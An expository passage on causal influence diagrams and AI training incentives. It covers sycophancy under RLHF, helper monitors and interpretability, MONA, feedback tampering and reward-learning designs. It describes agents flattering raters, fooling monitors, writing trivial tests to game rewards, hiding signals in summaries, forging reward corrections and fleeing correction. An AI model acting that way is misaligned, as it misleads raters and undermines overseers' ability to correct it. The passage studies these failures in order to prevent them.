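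$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In the rated-answer example, this multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{2/\beta}$. If the starting model flatters 10% of the time, the trained model flatters 45% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 86% when $\beta = 0.5$, with the same 2-point difference in scores.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism for a reward model with unlimited data and a policy that reaches the optimum exactly. The main result, as summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), is that the direction of the drift depends on the covariance, under the starting policy, between the learned reward and a signal that an answer endorses the user's view. If flattery is the signal, the covariance in the example is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times (9 - 7) = 0.18$. Because this is positive, even a little training makes flattery more common. On this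 analysis, sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves, not from a failure of the reward model that learned them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also proposes a correction to the reward, supported by a proof but no experiments.

Many developers collect comparisons between two answers instead of separate ratings, and this can change which answer wins. A rater who compares the plain answer with the flattering one reads both. If charm adds 4 points to whatever the rater is reading, both answers get them, and the plain answer wins by 11 to 9. The flattering answer wins only if it alone gets the bonus. Something like this seems to happen in real preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

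### When developers retrain the reward model

After a round of training, developers may collect ratings of the new policy's answers, refit the reward model and train again. With subscripts for the rounds, this creates the path

$$D_1 \to H_1 \to F_1 \to \theta_2 \to U_2.$$

An answer in the first round can change a rater, whose rating then changes the reward model that scores the second round. This can give the assistant an incentive to influence the rater only if the second-round score $U_2$ counts towards its objective when it chooses $D_1$.

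Suppose a flattering answer now scores 5 and a plain answer scores 7, but flattery makes raters fond of the assistant, so they add 4 points to every answer in the next round. Plain answers in both rounds total $7 + 7 = 14$, while flattery followed by a plain answer totals $5 + 11 = 16$. A training algorithm will make the assistant answer plainly in the first round if it judges first-round answers only by first-round scores, but will make it flatter in that round if it credits those answers with the scores from both rounds.

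In the usual loop, each training run uses only the scores of its own reward model. First-round answers can therefore affect second-round scores through their influence on raters, but the first-round policy is not trained to maximise those scores. Raters may still change from round to round as they get used to what the assistant writes, and the reward model will change with them.

Small changes to the training procedure can again reward answers for influencing their raters. Suppose developers have people rate a batch of answers, refit the reward model on those ratings, and use it to score the same batch. Each answer's score then depends partly on the rating it received. Many reinforcement learning methods make an answer more likely whenever a high reward follows it, however the answer produced that reward. Developers who try several versions of an assistant and keep the one with the best live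 ratings also select for influence on raters, even if each version was trained on a frozen reward model. The causal path from the system's actions through human feedback to its reward is even shorter if people update the reward function while the system is acting.

Some influence on raters between rounds is desirable. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters examples of the current policy's behaviour before they give new feedback, because good feedback depends on what the system can do. For example, a route along a cliff edge is best for a perfect driver but terrible for a clumsy one. In their simulations, an agent that never made random moves earned an average of 7.92 when simulated raters knew this, but only 3.49 when they thought it moved at random 10% of the time. Accurate beliefs usually led to the best results, but an agent that did move at random 10% of the time earned 1.47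 with raters who knew this and 3.11 with raters who thought it made no random moves.

This recommendation deliberately adds an arrow from the policy to the human state. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish this influence from manipulation by whether the examples are representative, and advise developers to sample examples from the policy's real behaviour without hiding failures. The distinction is easy to apply if developers choose the examples, but less reliable if the system learns that behaving well in them leads to more generous ratings later.

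### Conversations of several turns

In a conversation, the same problem can arise without any retraining. The assistant's first message $D_1$ affects the user's state $H_1$, which affects their state $H_2$ when they judge a later message:

$$D_1 \to H_1 \to H_2 \to U_2.$$

With the numbers from the example of two training rounds, an assistant that maximises the total rating for the conversation should flatter first and answer plainly afterwards, whereas one that maximises each turn's rating separately should answer plainly throughout. Crediting a single thumbs-up at the end of the conversation to every message also creates an incentive to influence the user's feedback.

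The assistant also sees the user's reply before it writes again, so it can compliment users and continue only with those who liked it. Its first message can therefore help it find out which users are susceptible. In the single-answer example, it could target them only if some earlier sign identified them.

Training on ratings of single responses rules out this kind of planning across turns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, developers had not yet widely trained language models on feedback about multi-turn interactions. If such feedback becomes common, developers will learn more about whether an assistant is useful over time, but training will also credit earlier messages for their effects on the user.

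### A helper for the rater

One proposed remedy is to give the rater a helper, usually another AI system, that points out errors or warns of manipulation. The helper reads the answer and gives advice $A$, so the diagram gains the path

$$D \to A \to H \to U.$$

The path $D \to H \to U$ remains because the rater still reads the answer. By the graphical criterion, the assistant can still have an instrumental control incentive on the rater's state, and it can now have one on the advice too, since it may get a better rating by fooling the helper.

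A helper can still change what the assistant does. Suppose it notices flattery with probability $q$ and warns the rater, who is then not charmed. Flattery then earns an average of $9 - 4q$, so a plain answer is better if the helper catches more than half of all flattery. The graph cannot show this, because its arrows are the same however good the helper is.

The catch rate also depends on the assistant. If the helper catches 90% of crude flattery and 30% of subtle flattery, crude flattery earns 5.4 and subtle flattery earns 7.8. The optimal assistant uses subtle flattery, so the helper's average catch rate before training is a poor guide to how well it will protect raters afterwards. The problem is serious when the helper is weaker than the system it monitors.

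### Feedback on the system's internals

Raters might do better if they could also see how the system arrived at its answer. *Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. A rater who learned this way that an assistant was planning to mislead them could give it a low rating even if the answer looked good.

Let $N$ be the network's internal activity, $B$ its behaviour, and $I$ the interpretation that the rater sees. The main arrows are

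$$N \to B \to H \to U \qquad\text{and}\qquad N \to I \to H.$$

If the behaviour $B$ is the decision, the interpretation $I$ does not depend on it, so there can be no instrumental control incentive on $I$. If the internal activity $N$ is the decision, a path runs from the decision through the interpretation to the rating. Training then creates an incentive for internal activity that looks harmless to the interpreter. In both cases the path through the rater's state remains.

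So it is important to know which node is the decision. *Discovering Agents* (2022) provides algorithms that can help, using causal experiments to identify agents and their decisions. They rely on a *mechanised causal graph*, which adds a *mechanism node* for each ordinary variable to represent the function that determines it. An arrow from one mechanism node to another means that changing the first and retraining the system, with all other mechanisms held fixed, would change the second.

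In the rated-answer example with a live rater, if we change the rating function so that charm adds nothing and then retrain the assistant, it gives plain answers instead of flattering ones. So there is an arrow from the mechanism of the rating to the mechanism of the assistant's answer. But people still react to flattery the same way, so there is no arrow from the mechanism of the rating to the mechanism of their mood. This is evidence that the answer is a decision and the mood is not.

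We can apply the same test to the network. If raters reward different behaviour, training produces different weights and therefore different internal activity in response to the same question. But the final step from internal activity to output works the same way whatever the raters reward. In this graph, only the internal activity can be the decision, so the incentive to fool the interpreter is possible. This result depends on which variables we include, because if we left out the internal activity, the behaviour would adapt to the feedback and would itself count as the decision.

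Mechanism nodes also explain why training a policy against a frozen reward model still produces flattery. If we changed how raters respond to charm and repeated the whole procedure, both the reward model and the policy would change. The raters' mechanism therefore affects the policy's mechanism through the reward model's, even though no individual answer affects its own score through a rater.

A helper and an assistant are supposed to be adversaries, but depending on the goals they have picked up in training, both might do better by misleading the rater together. If each takes the other's behaviour as given, they may be unable to coordinate. But a helper that reasons about its whole policy, as *functional decision theory* recommends, might take into account that the assistant's training responds to that policy, and use this to make the assistant cooperate. This could happen even if both systems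 care only about the current step.

### Approval of single steps

Another remedy cuts the paths between steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action $a_i$ to maximise the reward for that step plus the expected rewards for all later steps:

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}[\,r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T\,].$$

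MONA trains the action only on

$$r_i^I + r_i^A,$$

where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an approver's estimate of how much the action will help later. The approver must predict this without waiting to see how things turn out. All of the system's trained foresight then comes from someone else's judgment.

Under MONA, flattery in the first turn of the two-turn conversation is worth 5 plus the approver's approval, and a plain answer is worth 7 plus approval. The assistant flatters only if the approver thinks flattery will help the rest of the conversation by over 2 points more than a plain answer would. The generous rating in the second turn no longer affects the assistant's choice in the first.

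Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper states that a MONA agent choosing action $a_i$ has an instrumental control incentive on the resulting state $s_i$ and on $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has one on $s_i$, the current reward, and all later states and rewards.

The proof applies the graphical criterion to the two diagrams. For an ordinary agent, every later reward $r_j$ is a utility node at the end of a path

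$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j,$$

so all these states and rewards meet the criterion. For a MONA agent choosing $a_i$, the only utility nodes are $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. The action still affects later states, but no path leads from those states to either utility node. Strictly speaking, the diagrams only *admit* the incentives that remain.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on programming problems with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests and then a program. A fixed language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length, and it had ten times the weight of the test score. The tests play the same part as the user's mood in the conversation,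 since the model can change them early to get an easier judgment later.

The experiment used 649 training problems, 500 evaluation problems and ten training runs for each method. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training gave the test-writing step credit for the program's score. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, its test used a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. The ordinary model scored highly on its own tests but badly on separate, high-quality ones. The MONA model sorted the list, and it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones.

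Repeating a correct test ten times barely reduced the ordinary model's first-step reward, because all ten copies were valid. MONA removed the reason to write useless tests, but it did not reward thorough ones either. The experiment had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues told the model in its prompts that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, so that training would have something to improve. They think this affected what the model tried during training.

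Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA in a grid game with longer sequences. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. Heath (2026) confirmed from the published data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. The MONA agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always used the trick, and the agent unlearned it. This is good evidence that MONA removes the reward for the trick rather than just keeping the agent from discovering it.

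A system trained with MONA will not learn an excellent long-term strategy if the approver cannot see its value. MONA also cannot address motives that come from outside this training. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge in a blog post about the method that an agent might still reason about its future selves and commit them to a plan, even though the training gives it no reason to.

### The approver is still a person

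Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval $r_i^A$. If a person gives the approval, the path $a_i \to H \to r_i^A$ is the one-step path from the rated-answer example, and flattery is rewarded for the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot solve sycophancy in single responses. Rating a chatbot's responses one at a time is already close to MONA.

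They argue that it is still an improvement, because single actions are usually easier to evaluate than long plans and can do less damage. This depends on the size of each step. One click is easy to judge, but a step could be a forty-page report that is misleading throughout. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough for the approver to judge accurately, which may mean very small steps for a very capable system.

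The approval must also not depend on outcomes, as another experiment shows. A model summarised loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then used its summary to accept or reject them. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, which was more negative for English applicants than for Welsh ones. MONA did not teach it to do this. But the hidden signals returned when the approval for a summary was based on the decision a frozen model made after reading it. The summaries influenced the frozen model, and the approval rewarded this. A human approver who finished the task personally and reported the result could be influenced in the same way.

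The monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, and the model still hid nationality even though it would have gained by mentioning it. The hidden signals therefore may not have been an attempt to fool the monitor. The researchers suspect that the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training began.

Developers could replace the human approver with a learned model. Heath tried this in the grid game and saw no cheating, but even in the best run the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, so the agent probably trained too briefly to learn either the task or how to cheat. A learned approver would in any case have the same weakness as a frozen reward model.

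In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked whether the system would simply learn actions that look good to its judges. A co-author replied that he would expect the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, and recommended letting the approver see the immediate result of each action to avoid simple mistakes. That result is the next page for an agent that clicks on links, but for a chatbot it is the user's reply, and showing the approver that reply would put the user's mood back on the path to the approval.

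## Reward functions that people update while the agent acts

Freezing the reward model prevents an agent from gaining by influencing its raters, but it also prevents the raters from correcting the model's mistakes. If the agent finds a way to score highly without doing what people want, the frozen model will go on rewarding it. Everitt and colleagues call this *reward gaming*. One remedy is to keep updating the reward function with people's feedback while the agent acts. The feedback then affects how the agent's later actions score, so the agent may gain by influencing it.

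### Intended and implemented rewards

The *intended reward parameters*, $\Theta^*$, describe what the user wants. The *implemented reward parameters*, $\Theta_t$, are the numbers that the agent's reward program uses at time $t$. Feedback is supposed to bring the implemented parameters closer to the intended ones. *Feedback tampering* occurs when the agent inappropriately influences this feedback. In one of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical examples, an AI system runs a city according to preferences residents submit on a website, and discovers that it can submit preferences itself. In another, a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, and tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy a luxurious afterlife.

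Their running example is a grid in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The version here combines features of several of their grids, with numbers that keep the arithmetic short. There are three rocks and two diamonds, and at the end the agent receives

$$U = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

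The user wants diamonds and dislikes rocks, so the intended parameters are $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The program mistakenly starts with the signs reversed. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both numbers. If it visits a parameter tile, the program receives a forged correction that sets both numbers to $+1$. The agent has time to visit either tile and then move everything it likes.

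Let $D_1$ be the decision about which tile to visit, $F$ the feedback that results, and $\Theta_2$ the parameters after the feedback. $D_2$ is the later decision about what to gather, and $S$ is what ends up in the goal area. Suppose that at $D_2$ the agent gathers whatever the program then rewards. The possible results are:

| First visit | Final contents of the goal area | Reward under the final parameters | Reward under the initial parameters | Intended reward |
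|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tile | 3 rocks | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| The user | 2 diamonds | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| The parameter tile | 3 rocks and 2 diamonds | 5 | 1 | −1 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it will receive under the final parameters. It visits the parameter tile, gathers everything and receives a reward of 5. The decisive path is $D_1 \to F \to \Theta_2 \to U$, because the agent gains by changing how the program scores the goal area. Removing the parameter tile would not make this agent visit the user, because it would still prefer the 3 points for rocks to the 2 for diamonds.

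An honest correction follows the same causal path as a forged one, so somebody has to judge which influence on the feedback is inappropriate, as with charm.

### Planning with the current reward function

An agent has no reason to change its future reward function if it evaluates its plans with the one it has now. Everitt and colleagues credit this idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), such an agent simulates the states each policy would lead to and scores them with the current or initial reward function. In the gridworld, the utility for $D_1$ becomes the value of $S$ under $\Theta_1$, and the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to this utility disappears.

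The agent must therefore be able to compute the reward of a hypothetical state. Learning to predict rewards from experience is not a safe substitute. An agent that steps on the parameter tile a few times by accident will learn that high rewards follow, and a good predictor will then lead it back to the tile.

At $D_2$ the agent plans with $\Theta_2$, which may differ from $\Theta_1$, so it might carry rocks into the goal area in the morning and carry them out again in the afternoon. Designers can deal with this *time inconsistency* in two ways.

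A *TI-aware* agent anticipates it. At $D_1$ it predicts what its later self will do with the new parameters, and judges the result by the old ones. The relevant numbers are those under the initial parameters: 3 for visiting neither tile, −2 for visiting the user and 1 for the parameter tile. So the agent stays away from both tiles and gathers rocks, which is the worst result for the user. The decisive path is now

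$$D_1 \to F \to \Theta_2 \to D_2 \to S \to U.$$

The agent has an incentive to protect its reward function, which is useful against vandals and accidents but harmful when the reward function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues imagine a grid where an expert and a fool both chase a TI-aware agent to give it feedback. The agent flees from both at first. After one of them catches it, it flees only from the other, so if the fool catches it first, it keeps fleeing from the expert.

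A *TI-unaware* agent plans as if its later decisions will serve its current reward function. At $D_1$ it expects to gather three rocks and score 3 whichever tile it visits. In its model of the world, $\Theta_2$ cannot help $D_2$ achieve the current objective, so the information link from $\Theta_2$ to $D_2$ is nonrequisite. Deleting that link leaves no path from the feedback to the utility, so the agent has no incentive to tamper with the feedback. Because the link does exist in reality, the analysis requires two diagrams, one for the world and one for the agent's beliefs about it.

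Suppose the user stands on the shortest route to the rocks. The TI-unaware agent heads for the rocks, walks over the user's tile and receives the correction. It then plans with the new parameters and gathers the two diamonds, as the user wanted. This result depends on where the user stands. If the route misses both tiles, the agent gathers rocks. If the parameter tile is on the way, the agent steps on it by accident and gathers everything. Developers using this design have to make sure that correct feedback is much more likely to reach the agent than incorrect feedback.

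A learning algorithm may produce either kind of agent without anyone choosing it. SARSA may be naturally TI-aware, since it estimates how good a decision is given what the agent actually does afterward. Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will do the best it can afterward, may be naturally TI-unaware.

### When indifference to updates fails

The TI-unaware agent lacks an incentive to tamper only if the reward parameters are private and uninformative about the world, and the reward function does not measure them.

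*Private* means that the parameters affect the world only through the agent's own decisions. Suppose instead that a guard inspects the reward program and opens a shed with four more rocks to any agent that values both rocks and diamonds. The agent then expects 7 points for visiting the parameter tile and 3 otherwise, so it goes to the tile. The new path is $D_1 \to F \to \Theta_2 \to S \to U$. Similarly, when AI systems read each other's programs before making agreements, an agent may need to change its reward function to get a good deal.

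The parameters can also carry information about something the agent cannot see. For example, the user might give a different correction when there are more rocks behind a wall. The agent could then use the new parameters to work out where to look, so they would be useful for choosing $D_2$ even if it cares only about its current objective. This gives the agent a reason to provoke a correction, but not to obey it.

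Finally, the reward function must evaluate states of the world, not its own parameters. If the initial program also gave five bonus points for ending with both parameters at $+1$, the direct path $D_1 \to F \to \Theta_2 \to U$ would return, and the agent would visit the parameter tile to collect the bonus.

Even when all these conditions hold, the agent does nothing to preserve the user's ability to correct it. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. Even if a TI-unaware agent predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change the reward function after that, it starts the process because its current reward function favours more diamonds.

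### An experiment with current values

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a practical version of planning by current values. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it. It then scores both resulting policies using the agent's current reward estimates. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the method discards the experience.

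One of the seven tasks is a rocks-and-diamonds grid. Diamonds earn 1 point per step and rocks lose 1, but a switch makes the observed reward for rocks $+10$. Ordinary training led the agent to exploit the switch. With the new method, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward, both here and in the other six tasks. Predicting the effects of a longer stretch of training was important. Comparing policies before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent exploitation, because by the time the policy changed, the agent's estimates already favoured the new behaviour.

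The agents had first learned from data in which nobody exploited the reward. In the rocks-and-diamonds task, these data came from a version of the grid without the switch. In a different grid task, the method did no better than ordinary training when it lacked such data. A simpler control froze the reward model after the initial learning and dropped the check. It also matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but it failed badly where the frozen model contained errors.

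The method is closer to the TI-aware design than to the TI-unaware one, since it predicts how learning would change the agent and rejects changes that look bad by the agent's current values. This works well when the initial values are right. In the gridworld with reversed signs, the same check would tend to discard the user's correction, because an agent that learned from it would gather diamonds, which score −2 by the initial values. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated initial values can entrench bad preferences.

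### Learning the intended reward directly

Another approach removes the implemented parameters from the objective. The agent's utility is the value of $S$ under the *intended* parameters $\Theta^*$, which it never observes. The agent starts with a probability for each possible $\Theta^*$ and treats feedback only as evidence, using it to update these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants only diamonds or only rocks, with a reward of $+1$ for each piece of the wanted kind and $-1$ for each piece of the other. If it gathers either kind without asking, its expected reward is 0. If it visits the user first, its expected reward is $\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times 3 = 2.5$. So it visits the user, learns that the user wants diamonds, and gathers both of them. It has no reason to visit the parameter tile, because it knows that the forged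 correction would be the same whatever the user wanted.

The agent cannot plan to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. For every policy $\pi$ and every possible value $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,P(\Theta^* = \theta \mid \text{states and feedback})\,] = P(\Theta^* = \theta).$$

Before the agent asks, its probability for diamonds is 1/2. Afterwards, the probability will be 1 or 0 with equal chances, so the average is still 1/2. At the parameter tile, the probability would certainly stay at 1/2.

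A path still runs from the first decision through the feedback to the utility, $D_1 \to F \to D_2 \to S \to U$. The TI-aware agent has a similar path, but its $D_2$ serves a different objective from $D_1$, so at $D_1$ the agent has to manage its later self almost as if it were another agent. Here both decisions serve the same objective, so changing the feedback can help only by making $D_2$ better informed. The only remaining incentive is therefore to make the feedback *more informative*.

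This incentive is often welcome. It gives the agent a reason to repair a broken microphone, to keep the user able to speak and to hold off on an irreversible diamond-making process until it knows more. But it can also lead the agent to wake the user at night or force them to answer questions. In the gridworld, the answer is worth 2.5 points and the reward counts only rocks and diamonds, so the agent loses no points by interrogating the user. If the reward function also subtracted points for the user's distress, and the agent knew how many, the agent would leave the user alone at 4 points but still interrogate them at 2.

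### The likelihood that somebody has to supply

Bayes' rule requires a *likelihood*, the probability of each piece of feedback given the user's real wishes $\Theta^*$ and the situation. The designer has to supply the likelihood, because the agent never observes $\Theta^*$ and so cannot learn from experience which feedback goes with which wishes.

Suppose the parameter tile is replaced with a fool who always asks for rocks. With the correct likelihood, the fool's answer has probability 1 whether the user wants rocks or diamonds, so the agent's belief stays at one half. If the designer instead specifies that the fool is as reliable as the user, and the fool is nearer, the agent asks the fool, becomes certain that the user wants rocks, and gathers all three. The agent did not try to bias its feedback, but the user still ends up with −3. If the agent is sure enough of its conclusion, it will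 also see no point in asking the user, and may ignore a later correction.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs. People could correct the likelihood while the agent is running, and the agent could be TI-unaware about these corrections. It would then seek feedback about what the user wants without resisting changes to how it interprets that feedback. But like any TI-unaware agent, it would also have no incentive to help people make those changes.

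### The reward function a safe policy would have produced

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe an agent that must maximise whatever reward function somebody writes and puts in an envelope. If somebody wrote the function an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it is. If somebody is due to write it in an hour, the agent can write it instead. But the agent gains nothing by forging the message if it must maximise the reward function that somebody *would have* written in an hour had nobody turned the agent on.

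Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea using a fixed *safe policy*. The agent predicts what feedback people would have given if the safe policy had chosen the actions, and works out the reward parameters $\tilde\Theta$ that this feedback would have produced. It then chooses its real actions to maximise the value of the real $S$ under $\tilde\Theta$. This is a nested counterfactual, like the rating a flattering answer would get from a rater whom nobody had flattered. Like the current-reward-function designs, it is a special case of an objective that leaves out chosen causal paths.

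If the safe policy in the gridworld is to walk to the user and stop, the user would supply the intended parameters under that policy. The agent does not yet know these parameters, so it has a reason to visit the user before gathering the diamonds. It gains nothing by going to the parameter tile, because the safe policy never goes there. No path leads from $D_1$ to the hypothetical feedback. As with direct learning, the real feedback matters to the agent only as information, so the incentive to interrogate the user remains.

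This design tolerates some errors that make direct learning fail. Suppose the designer swaps two labels, so that the agent thinks people who want rocks say "diamonds" and vice versa. A direct learner that hears "diamonds" concludes that the user wants rocks and gathers them. The counterfactual agent draws the same wrong conclusion, but it also predicts that such a user would have said "diamonds" under the safe policy. The reward model interprets that answer as a request for diamonds, so the two mistakes cancel. The agent would still be misled if it mistook an unreliable source for a reliable one.

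The choice of safe policy matters just as much. If the safe policy stood still, nobody would have corrected the reversed signs, and the agent would gather rocks. Behaviour that only a capable agent would discover poses a similar problem. People gave feedback during operation to catch such behaviour, but they would never have seen it under a modest safe policy, so the hypothetical feedback may contain no objection to it.

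For systems that only answer questions, Armstrong has proposed a simpler way to train on a counterfactual, by randomising whether anyone reads the answer. Developers would reward the system only for unread answers, because their scores cannot depend on how the answers affected people.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

The formal theory of Armstrong and colleagues covers any process by which an agent learns its own reward function. Let $h$ be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $P(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the process then gives to the reward function $R$. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there are fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$, which depend only on the environment $\mu$, such that

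$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions can help it learn which environment it is in, but they cannot change which reward function is right in that environment. Direct learning and the counterfactual design both satisfy this definition. The implemented parameters in the gridworld do not, because they depend on which tile the agent visits, even within the same environment.

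A weaker property is *unriggability*, which a process has if the expected reward function is the same under every policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the two properties with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1.

If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child asks the mother. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the choice of parent doesn't change the probability of either answer. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's reward function depends on whom the child asked.

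An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has probability one half, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

A riggable process can make an agent choose an action that is worse by *every* reward function it might learn. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever the child's career, the child still asks her, and gets $10 - 1 = 9$ instead of the 1 point for asking the father. An agent may also avoid learning. In a grid version of the example, both parents would say "doctor", and an agent that asks nobody keeps an equal mixture of the two reward functions. The trained agent went straight for the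 banker's money, for a nominal score of 4.9 but a score of −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. An agent using the counterfactual construction went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If one allows a large enough set of environments, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward functions, and so the same optimal behaviour. But the constructed process can have strange rewards, so being uninfluenceable does not ensure that a process learns what anyone intended. In the case with independent answers, for example, when both parents would say "banker", the constructed process gives the child one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

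They also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A developer who wants the stronger guarantee must decide in advance what counts as asking, whom to ask and how to interpret the answer. But people want to update the reward function during operation because they don't expect to get everything right in advance.

### Which reward function is the intended one?

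Direct learning also assumes that the agent cannot change $\Theta^*$. If the agent could persuade the user to love rocks and hate diamonds, three rocks would score 3 points under the new wishes, while two diamonds score only 2 under the present ones. An agent that maximised satisfaction of the user's eventual wishes would therefore persuade the user. Its influence would follow the path $D_1 \to \Theta^* \to U$, which no improvement in the likelihood would remove.

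The designer could tell the agent to serve the user's present wishes, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question whether present wishes should always prevail. They describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. They group the current-reward-function design with objectives that follow a person's initial reward function. Such objectives can lock in early preferences. If the assistant instead follows Alice's later wishes, it has a reason to soothe her worries about her health, because she will then be easier to satisfy.

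Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under all the reward functions that the person could come to have. The ambiguity remains even if the assistant knows exactly what Alice wants at each moment and how its actions would change her. The assistant would learn more about each version of Alice from better feedback, but the designer would still have to decide which version's wishes to use as $\Theta^*$ in the objective.

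## Objectives that leave out effects passing through the person

Carroll and colleagues leave the designer of Alice's assistant to decide which version of her preferences it should serve. A designer who cannot decide can take the more modest approach of training the assistant so that it gains nothing by changing her preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general method for doing this. The agent still earns reward for what it does for Alice, but the training ignores anything it achieves through its influence on her preferences.

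### Delicate state

The method applies to *delicate* parts of the environment, which are both *subtle* (hard to specify a reward for) and *manipulable* (deliberate action can easily harm them). A person's political beliefs are an example. If designers could say which beliefs were good, they could reward an agent for promoting them, and an incentive to influence beliefs would matter less if deliberate influence rarely did harm.

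Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a reward may be hard to specify:

- There may be no defensible ranking of the possible states, or it may be unethical to write one down, as with users' political views.
- A ranking may exist, but we may not trust the designers to describe it correctly.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, an agent that changes the program may escape the penalty for changing it.
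- The law may forbid the reward. Deliberately moving the market price of an asset, for example, may count as market manipulation.
- The designers may want a division of labour. We may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences, and an AI system could have a similarly limited role.

A rater's state of mind can be subtle for several of these reasons at once. It is hard to say what mood or opinions a rater should have, and it is hard to enforce a penalty for charming raters if the charmed raters must impose it.

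Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function does not necessarily remove the agent's incentive to influence it. The click-maximising recommender, for example, can still have an incentive to influence users' opinions. Removing this incentive makes the agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing the state are unlikely to harm it.

### Effects along chosen paths

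The method relies on a concept from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). One of the paper's examples is a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The manufacturer is thinking of changing the drug so that it no longer causes headaches, and wants to know how well it would then work.

To answer this question, the manufacturer needs to know how each patient would do with the drug and the amount of aspirin they would have taken *without* the drug. This removes the path from the drug through the headache to the aspirin and leaves everything else as it was. A trial that gave every patient the same dose of aspirin would not answer the question, because people also take aspirin for reasons unrelated to the drug.

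The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no effect when aspirin is held at the patient's untreated level, which is zero, but it works when aspirin is held at a fixed nonzero dose. Pearl calls the first result the *natural* direct effect and the second the *controlled* direct effect.

A *path-specific effect* extends the natural comparison to any set of paths. The analyst picks the arrows whose influence should count and compares an action $x$ with a reference action $x^*$. Every variable keeps its usual function, but only inputs along the chosen arrows take their new values. All other inputs keep the values they would have had under $x^*$. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome.

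One variable can therefore have two values in the same calculation. Suppose a rater's mood affects the rating directly, because cheerful people are generous, and indirectly, because cheerful people read more carefully. A designer who wanted to count only the indirect effect would need two values for mood. The function for careful reading would use the rater's new mood, and the function for the rating would use the mood under the reference action.

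### The objective

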